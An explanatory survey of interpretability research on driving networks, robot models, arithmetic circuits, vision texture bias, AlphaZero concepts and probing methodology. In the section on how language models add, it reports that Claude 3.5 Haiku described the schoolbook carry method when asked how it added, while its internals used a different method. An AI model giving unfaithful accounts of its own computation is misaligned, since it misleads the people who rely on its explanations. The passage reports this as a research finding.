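Probes can test more directly what a network encodes. Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020), in *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained an encoder on 50 hours of driving by the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, using only the autopilot's steering, acceleration and braking as labels. They then froze the encoder and trained linear probes to detect three hazards within 10 metres (a pedestrian in the lane, a vehicle in the lane and a red light) and to predict the car's angle to the lane. The table gives results in a simulated town that was not in the encoder's training data, with F1 scores out of 100.

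| Encoder | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Red light | Angle error, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26 | 50 | 42 | 24.7° |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 37 | 75 | 47 | 25.6° |
| Trained on driving actions | 47 | 81 | 75 | 6.3° |

Training on actions made all four quantities easier to decode, and the gains for red lights and lane angle were large even compared with ImageNet training. Pedestrians remained hard to detect. Another comparison suggests that the gains depend on the autopilot's reactions to hazards. Xiao and colleagues trained encoders to infer the action taken between two successive frames. With the autopilot's actions, the pedestrian score was 45, but with random driving it was 26, the same as for an untrained encoder.

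These results are the clearest evidence for rediscovery in driving, at least in the weak sense that the information is decodable. However, the encoder also receives the car's speed. A stopped car is probably close to a hazard, so the hazard probes may work partly because of the speed input rather than the image.

### Causal confusion

The same correlation can mislead the driving network. PilotNet and the encoder trained on the autopilot's actions both use imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, a network can predict braking very accurately from the light, without detecting pedestrians. When the network drives the car, the light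 comes on only after the network has braked, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian.

De Haan and colleagues tested whether this happens using a simple car-control task, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two policies (networks that choose actions) with the same design and the same demonstrations. One received the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. The other received random noise instead or, in the games, the original picture. Both learned to predict the expert's actions in new recordings almost perfectly. But when the policies had to perform the tasks, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the previous action played worse even though it predicted the expert better.

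Dequan Wang and colleagues tested driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the brake light is a thought experiment and that de Haan and colleagues added the misleading input to their control tasks by hand. The paper studies what it calls the copycat problem, in which a policy that receives a history of observations relies on the expert's previous action. The driving result from Grand Theft Auto V suggests that the problem isn't confined to artificial examples.

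Causal confusion weakens the argument that a network must represent lanes and pedestrians because the right action depends on them. In the recordings, something much simpler may also predict the right action. However, these experiments measured behaviour, not representations. A policy that copies its last action might still represent the pedestrian in a usable form but give that representation too little weight.

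### Driving models in 2026

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) examined a planner that receives images from one camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route (left, right or straight on). Because recent motion alone can give good scores on driving benchmarks, they designed the planner so that motion and route enter only through one vector, the query, which then gathers information from the image. They trained sparse autoencoders on this vector to split it into features.

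The features formed four groups, corresponding to left turns, right turns, slow or stationary driving and fast driving. The groups identified the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, but this is weak evidence about perception because the route was one of the inputs. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features directly and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

The image edits are more relevant. In one example, Gagvani and colleagues changed a green light to red and kept the other inputs the same. Several features shifted, and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. They then amplified individual features to test whether braking changed as expected from each feature's response to the edits. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance,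 and the correlation was only 0.17.

The planner can clearly respond to a traffic light, but the evidence that these features carry the information is weak. A feature that responds to a red light might represent the decision to stop rather than the light. The study also does not show that driving data alone produces a perception stage, because the planner's main vision network was pretrained and frozen, and another part learned from depth labels. All the tests used recorded scenes, so the car's actions never affected what happened next.

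Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the next stage of the pipeline, predicting where other vehicles will go, in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. Their models receive vehicle positions and a map instead of camera images, so they don't have to do perception. One model learned by imitating human drivers, another by trial and error in a simulator, and a third, SMART, by predicting the paths of several vehicles. Because SMART was trained to predict, it can't count as rediscovering prediction.

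Jeon and colleagues used linear probes to predict which square of an 8 × 8 grid around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The probes did better on the models' internal representations than on the raw input, mostly for simple cases such as vehicles driving straight. The researchers then altered a vehicle's representation in an early layer so that it encoded a different future position. A probe on a later layer showed a change in the model's plan for its own car in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the model trained by trial and error and 40 of 64 for SMART.

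This supports the view that the models use something like predictions in planning, although the researchers read the plan with a probe and did not measure the car's actual movements. The predictions also failed before collisions, when the imitation model represented the relevant vehicle strongly only in the last second or so. The model trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, based on far fewer collisions. Both models also drove worse when the researchers removed all other traffic, which should have made driving easier.

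### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the black bowl and place it on the plate", and outputs a robot's movements. OpenVLA, a model of this kind with about 7 billion parameters, combines the language model Llama 2 with pretrained vision networks and was then trained on nearly a million robot demonstrations. Any representations of objects that it contains may therefore come from the earlier training and not from learning to move a robot.

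Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained linear probes on all 33 of OpenVLA's hidden states, the first of which is the input to Llama 2's layers. The probes predicted object states, such as whether the bowl was on the plate or behind another object, and action states, such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl or should move towards the plate. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers for both types. Information about objects did not appear in earlier layers than information about actions, although the researchers had expected this pipeline-like order.

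The researchers warn that their ten simulated tasks were too similar for a proper test. Everything except two bowls started in the same place each time, and the robot always put a bowl on a plate. The accuracy figures also need to be compared with a baseline. They kept any label that was true in 1% to 99% of the training frames, and a probe that always answers "false" is 95% accurate for a label that is true in 5% of them.

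Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, used a stronger comparison. Their probes were better at recovering the change from one state of the environment to the next when given OpenVLA's internal activity than when given its input embeddings. The researchers take this as evidence that OpenVLA contains a model of how its environment changes.

Behavioural tests suggest that these models don't reliably use whatever they represent about object positions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites a study in which small changes to object positions reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0% on LIBERO, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues' tasks come from. A newer model, π0.5, succeeded at most 38% of the time. A probe trained and tested on a fixed layout can't reveal this weakness, because memorising the plate's usual position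 works as well as detecting it.

Grant and colleagues tested whether such models represent objects or remembered locations. They recorded a model's internal activity during one task. They then inserted that activity into two layers of the part that generates actions while the model faced a different scene and instruction. If the activity represented something like "pick up the cup", the robot should look for the cup in the new scene. If it represented a path to a fixed location, the robot should repeat the old movement. π0.5 followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in two other models, SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

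They repeated the test on a real robot arm, after moving the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and either grasped nothing or picked up another block that happened to be there.

This is strong evidence that the inserted activity specifies locations rather than objects. It is weaker evidence about the model as a whole, because the affected layers are late ones, where activity is expected to resemble motor commands. Earlier layers may still represent the cup and its current position.

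Other interventions do change what these robots do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) reports altering the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and of a related model, π0, on a real arm. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, such steering changed speed and lift height, which belong to control rather than perception. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Aiden Swann and colleagues in which intervening on features inside π0.5 changed which object a real robot chose when it had no instruction. Object choice is closer to the output of a perception stage, but the model could choose a different object without tracking where each one is, because each object usually appeared in the same place in the demonstrations.

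## The case that networks find methods no pipeline had

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who began with an old stage and looked for it in a network. A probe for part-of-speech tags tests only for those tags, so it can't uncover a method that nobody has thought of. To find one, researchers have to work out what a network computes without fixing the categories in advance. They have come closest to a complete account in very small networks that do arithmetic.

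### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. An ordinary program adds the two numbers and subtracts the modulus if the total reaches it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition with a modulus of 113 and worked out its method from the trained weights.

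The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 6 follows 5. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these first, and got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

The trained network places the numbers around a circle. If P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency, the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P. Adding b then amounts to rotating a's position by b's angle, which the network does with two identities from school trigonometry:

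cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A third identity compares the result with each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, and here the angle is k(a + b − c)/P turns. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or P, so every cosine is 1. For any other c, a + b − c is not a multiple of P. Because P is prime and k is smaller than P, k(a + b − c) isn't one either, so every cosine is below 1 and the right answer always has the highest score.

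For example, 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7 is 2. At frequency 1, the coordinates of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97) and those of 4 are (−0.90, −0.43). The first two identities combine them into (−0.22, 0.97), the position of 2. The table gives the scores for two frequencies with equal weights.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
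| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because wrong answers that score high on one frequency score low on the other. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would be far too sensitive to small errors, since the best wrong answer would score 0.998.

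The network that Nanda and colleagues examined uses five frequencies, and a weighted sum of cosines at those frequencies explains 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one frequency from the output made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five frequencies cut its loss (the prediction error it was trained to reduce) by 70%. Because these are interventions, they show that the network uses the circles. Most of the probing studies in language and speech could not show this for the categories they tested.

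### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the familiar circle is one of several solutions to the task. They trained one-layer transformers with a modulus of 59. Some had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position draws on the others, and some had attention fixed at a constant value. The networks with ordinary attention used the method above, which the paper calls the Clock. Those with constant attention also placed the numbers on circles, but then used a different method.

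The Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, and attention makes that possible. Without it, the network averages the two positions and works with the midpoint. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite. All three pairs add up to 4, so a midpoint anywhere on the line through 2 and 8 means "4". The network in effect works out which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint, which is why Zhong and colleagues call the method the Pizza. Its score for answer c is

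|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor doesn't depend on c, so it leaves the peak in the right place, but it shrinks towards zero when a and b are nearly opposite. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre of the clock face, although the sums differ. Using several circles with different arrangements reduces the problem. One Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time when the researchers left it a single circle, and 91.4% of the time when they left it three.

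When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened the attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock. Many networks used neither method. Across all the settings they tried, only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular arrangements, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others had lines or more complicated curves, which the paper leaves largely unexplained.

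Later work has found more similarities among these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one abstract procedure. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the networks tend to share the geometry of their outputs but differ in their intermediate layers. These similarities don't make the networks any more like the ordinary program.

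Multiplication looked messier until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed it with a more suitable mathematical tool. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 5. The network in effect adds the exponents on a circle. Engineers already knew this method, since a slide rule also multiplies by adding logarithms, but they are unlikely to have chosen it for a computer program.

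### How language models add

Ordinary addition can show that a network has used a method other than the standard one, which modular addition can't show because there is no standard procedure for adding arbitrary symbols. Children learn to add column by column from the right, carrying a 1 where needed, and a language model's training text presumably contains many descriptions of this.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described in the Transformer Circuits Thread how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They split the model's activity into features and traced how these influence one another. On one path, which is approximate, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. A parallel path handles only the last digit, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95. The last-digit step resembles the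 addition table that children memorise, but the model doesn't carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the approximate path determines the tens digit by itself.

The last-digit feature is also active outside explicit sums. In a list of academic citations, the model predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. Replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" inside the model changed its prediction to 1998.

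When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers examined the features behind the 95 in this longer exchange and found the same parallel paths. They attribute the mismatch between explanation and method to training, in which the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add by whatever method reduces its errors. It may be possible to reduce this mismatch. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes training models to give explanations that agree with the results of interpretability experiments, and presents evidence that the models draw on privileged access to their own mechanisms.

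Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something close to the Clock in three other models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each represents a number from 0 to 99 by its size along a line and its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of 2 shows whether the number is even. In GPT-J, attention in roughly layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build the same kind of representation for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Replacing a number's full vector with this simple description preserved about 86% of its effect on the right answer's score. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the middle layers combine the two numbers, so it remains a hypothesis that these models use trigonometric identities.

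*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a less orderly method, in which many neurons each apply a crude rule, such as favouring answers in a certain range, and their combined outputs produce the right answer. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. For example, a neuron that favours every sum ending in 5 applies a crude rule, and its activity also repeats every 10 numbers.

Other evidence points to a method closer to the one taught in school. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and changed one digit of an answer by intervening on the matching group. They found such groups even in models that read a number like 347 as a single symbol. The main difference from column addition is in the carry. A language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to predict any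 carry from the columns to the right. According to Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, models use a shortcut that looks only one column ahead. In 123 + 214 + 365 = 702, the tens add up to 9, which gives no carry by itself. The units add up to 12, and carrying the 1 raises the tens to 10, but the shortcut doesn't take this into account.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and round it down. If r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on, the estimate is

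carry = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + … + noise, rounded down

For the hundreds column of the same sum, this is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, which rounds down to 1. Noise of −0.03 would turn the carry into 0 and the answer into 602. The paper fits a standard deviation of 0.05 for sums of three numbers, which would produce this error about a third of the time. For sums of five numbers, the fitted standard deviation is 0.25. Consistent with this, *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that errors cluster where the sum is close to the point at which the carry changes, and that in some models an error in one column doesn't make an error in another more likely. So the models seem to estimate the carry separately for each column, instead of taking it from the column before.

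At least one model's multiplication departs further from the school method. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit still had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one in 92.7% of cases, compared with 44.4% by chance. No step in long multiplication would get the digit wrong but keep its parity. However, the pattern was weaker in two related Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. The researchers also did not look inside the models.

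The format of the problem also matters. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer only on multiplication and found that it learns to represent the carry explicitly when the problems are suitably formatted. Some of the strangeness of language-model arithmetic may therefore come from having to write the leftmost digit of an answer first, even though carries move from right to left.

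### Texture, patches and invisible features

In vision, the challenge to the old pipeline concerns the step from parts to whole objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks chose among 16 categories, and the researchers compared how often they chose each:

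shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that matched neither don't count.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues then re-rendered the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The design therefore allows a network to use shape, but texture is usually enough to classify ordinary photographs.

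*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed how little a network needs the arrangement of an image's parts to classify it. The paper's network, BagNet, looks for evidence of each category in small patches of the image and ignores where the patches are. With patches 33 pixels square, it had the right category among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues give 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A person would find it hard to recognise a picture that had been cut into patches of that size and shuffled.

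BagNet is odd evidence for new methods, though. Brendel and Bethge note that it closely resembles the bag-of-features models that were popular before deep learning, which also counted local features without regard to their position. They suggest that later networks improved on those models mostly by finer tuning, not by a different strategy. If so, image networks rediscovered a pipeline, but a cruder one than the sequence from edges to parts to objects. BagNet can't settle whether they did, because its designers prevented it from using the arrangement of features.

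The texture result also faces a serious challenge. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the mixed images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the texture often contains pieces of outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples of these problems. Participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons of each object's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

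Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. These results suggest the network depends mainly on local shape, such as a wheel or an ear, and much less on the overall outline. That is closer to the old pipelines' parts stage than the texture result suggested. But most of the test images were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so the percentages may not hold for harder images.

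Newer models depend less on local detail. In the same test, a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid, and models trained on images with captions came closest to people overall. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found, using mixed images, that standard encoders still favour texture, but that training with language shifts them markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift with a training schedule modelled on the development of human sight. Many networks from the 2010s strongly prefer texture, but this is not true of image networks in general.

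*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) goes further, arguing that networks use patterns people cannot see at all. An adversarial example is an image with a tiny change, usually invisible, that makes a network misclassify it. Ilyas and colleagues made such images and labelled each with the wrong category the change was meant to produce, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The labels would look wrong to a person, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the labelled categories.

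No engineer could have designed a stage for such features, so using them is perhaps the purest example of a foreign method. Researchers dispute how foreign the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small pieces of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit such features from those that only exploit blind spots in one network.

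### Chess concepts, old and new

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed its network at many points in training for concepts human players use, such as material balance and king safety. They could predict many of these concepts accurately from the trained network's activity. According to Nanda and colleagues' summary, the network learned many of them between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and reinvented human opening theory soon afterwards.

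This result supports rediscovery in the weak sense of decodable information, but by design it covers only concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't have. They used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, then searched the network for directions that distinguished the continuations it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only directions that were teachable, meaning that another AI player could learn them from examples, and new, meaning that a statistical comparison linked them more closely to AlphaZero's games than to human games.

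The concepts had no names, so Schut and colleagues turned them into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. The players attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. Practice could account for part of the gain, and four people are a small sample. Still, the experiment is some evidence that AlphaZero had learned concepts that were unfamiliar to the best human players but that they could understand.

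### Shared beginnings and missing pipelines

Modular addition and the new chess concepts never had a pipeline to rediscover, so they show that training can produce unfamiliar methods, but not that it favors them when a good staged method is available. Ordinary addition is stronger evidence, because its staged method is centuries old and the models can output a description of it. However, the order in which the models output digits makes that method awkward to apply, and the small multiplication network suggests that carries appear when the format allows them.

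The defender can also say that a network may share a pipeline's early stages and depart from it later. AlexNet fits this description well. It begins with edge filters and has detectors for parts of objects in its upper layers, yet it chose texture over shape more often than not, so it differs in how it weighs the evidence at the end. But the defender concedes a lot by saying this. Edge filters were the least distinctive part of the old vision systems, and if the final decision rests on local fragments, it is doubtful that the network rebuilt the stage that assembled parts into objects.

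Arithmetic doesn't fit the defence at all, because the unfamiliar element comes first. GPT-J already represents numbers as circles after its first layer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B combines a circular representation of months with ordinary addition. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around its circle of 12 months. When the researchers copied the relevant activity into an ordinary sum, the model answered "14". For month questions the model had got wrong, the same test produced the correct total in 63% of cases, so the error often came in converting the total back to a month.

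A programmer might well have written those three steps, but the middle one, addition, relies on 28 neurons that work with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and others. The model uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums. A network can therefore divide a task into steps that an engineer would recognise and still carry out one of them by a method no engineer would have chosen. A probe for the intermediate total would find it at the expected point in the sequence but would not show how the model had computed it.

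## Is the order real or a product of the measurement?

The claim that BERT tags words before it parses sentences depends on comparing probe scores between layers and between tasks. A score reflects the representation, how much the probe can learn by itself, and which examples the researcher chose. If the effect of either of the last two varies by layer or task, it can create an apparent order or hide a real one.

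### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part-of-speech tag, so "park" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

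On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of random ones right. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its 0.1-point gain in accuracy on real tags may therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

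The choice of measure also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover near the input, so a probe there can use it as a clue to the tag. This matters for the pipeline order because tagging is supposedly the first stage, and word identity alone is often enough to predict the tag. *Conditional probing* (2021) corrects for this by measuring what a layer adds for a probe that already has the word's input vector. With this correction, usable part-of-speech information persists much deeper in ELMo and in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, than researchers had thought.

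Control tasks have problems too. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe got 74% of random tags right, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the check on high probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, to rule out position as a shortcut for the probe.

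### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. One version, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs the full price. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block:

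code length = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns after training on the first i blocks.

In an invented example, each of 100 words has one of four possible tags. Encoding the first 10 tags takes 2 bits each, or 20 bits. A probe trained on those 10 words with vectors from layer A gives the right tag a probability of 0.5 for each of the next 40, which take 40 bits. After training on 50 words, the probability rises to 0.9, and the remaining 50 tags take about 8 bits, for a total of 68. With vectors from layer B, the probe is still at chance after 10 words, so the next 40 tags take 80 bits, but it also reaches 0.9 after 50 words. Its total is 108 bits. The two probes end up equally good, but the tags were harder to learn from layer B.

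The table gives results for ELMo with real and random tags. The code lengths, in thousands of bits, come from a second version of the method, which counts the probe's complexity directly as part of the length.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

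At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. Code length is also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 (97.48% vs. 97.31%), and with another it was higher at layer 2 (97.48% vs. 97.38%). The code lengths for the two layers were clearly different.

Voita and Titov then applied the method to seven of the edge-probing tasks. By the code in the table, layer 1 was best for all seven, from tagging to coreference. By the online code, layer 2 was very slightly better for entities and relation classification. So ELMo doesn't have one layer for syntax and a higher one for meaning, contrary to summaries of the 2018 results. A faint trace of the order remains, since moving from layer 1 to layer 2 lengthens the code by 21% for tagging but only 5% for relation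 classification. However, the code lengthens by 19% for both semantic roles and constituents. ELMo has only two contextual layers, which leaves little room for an order.

### Why a layer cannot add information

A more basic objection concerns the idea that information "appears" at some layer. Let T be a label such as a part of speech, S the sentence, and Rₗ all the vectors at layer l. The mutual information I(T; S) is the amount by which knowing the sentence reduces uncertainty about the label. Each layer computes its vectors only from those of the layer before, and processing can lose information but never create it. It follows that

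I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R₁) ≥ I(T; R₂) ≥ …

Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's output also loses no information, so I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S)), if no two sentences produce the same vectors. In that case, one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence. They consider the assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, though they set aside the limited precision of real computers.

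The vector for a single word is slightly different. At layer 0, the vector for "park" contains nothing about the word's neighbours, so that information arrives at layer 1. But if contextual vectors are unique, the vector identifies the whole sentence from layer 1 onward, and a perfect probe would do equally well at all of those layers.

"Parsing appears at layer 6" can therefore mean only that a certain kind of probe, trained on a certain amount of data, begins to extract the parse there, not that information about the parse arrives at that layer. A stronger probe might extract it at layer 2. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to study, but in 2020 they knew of hardly any attempt to define it rigorously. Code length is one candidate for such a definition.

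Their experiments also suggest that tagging may look early in BERT simply because context adds little information about a word's part of speech. They trained the strongest probes they could on multilingual BERT in 11 languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five languages, and the gain was never more than 9% of the total uncertainty about the tag. In the other six, the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible in theory and so must come from the difficulty of training the probes. For dependency labels, BERT gave more information in all 11 languages, by at most 12%.

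### Averages of layer numbers

Niu and colleagues tested how well the results published by Tenney and colleagues correlate with the pipeline order. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlates very strongly with that order (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005), while the centre of gravity correlates only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). Part of the gap arises because the last two tasks in the order, proto-roles and relation classification, have nearly even mixing weights, which puts their centre of gravity near layer 12 regardless of what that layer does. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence against an order among the other six tasks.

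The strong correlation also has a weakness. For all eight tasks, the largest single gain comes in the first four layers, and for six of them it comes in the first. The later tasks have higher expected layers mainly because their smaller gains continue further into the network. Since the expected layer multiplies each gain by its layer number, one point gained at layer 24 adds as much to the sum as 24 points at layer 1. A task that gains 10 points at layer 1 and nothing afterwards has an expected layer of 1. If it gained 2 more points at layer 24, its expected layer would be (10 × 1 + 2 × 24) / 12 = 4.8, although it gained nothing near layer 5.

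Niu and colleagues call this measure "layer torque" because a small gain in a late layer has a large effect, like a weight at the end of a long arm. They consider the averaging a statistical fallacy because layer numbers are ordinal. The numbers give the order of the layers but not the distances between them, so the step from layer 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 20 to 21.

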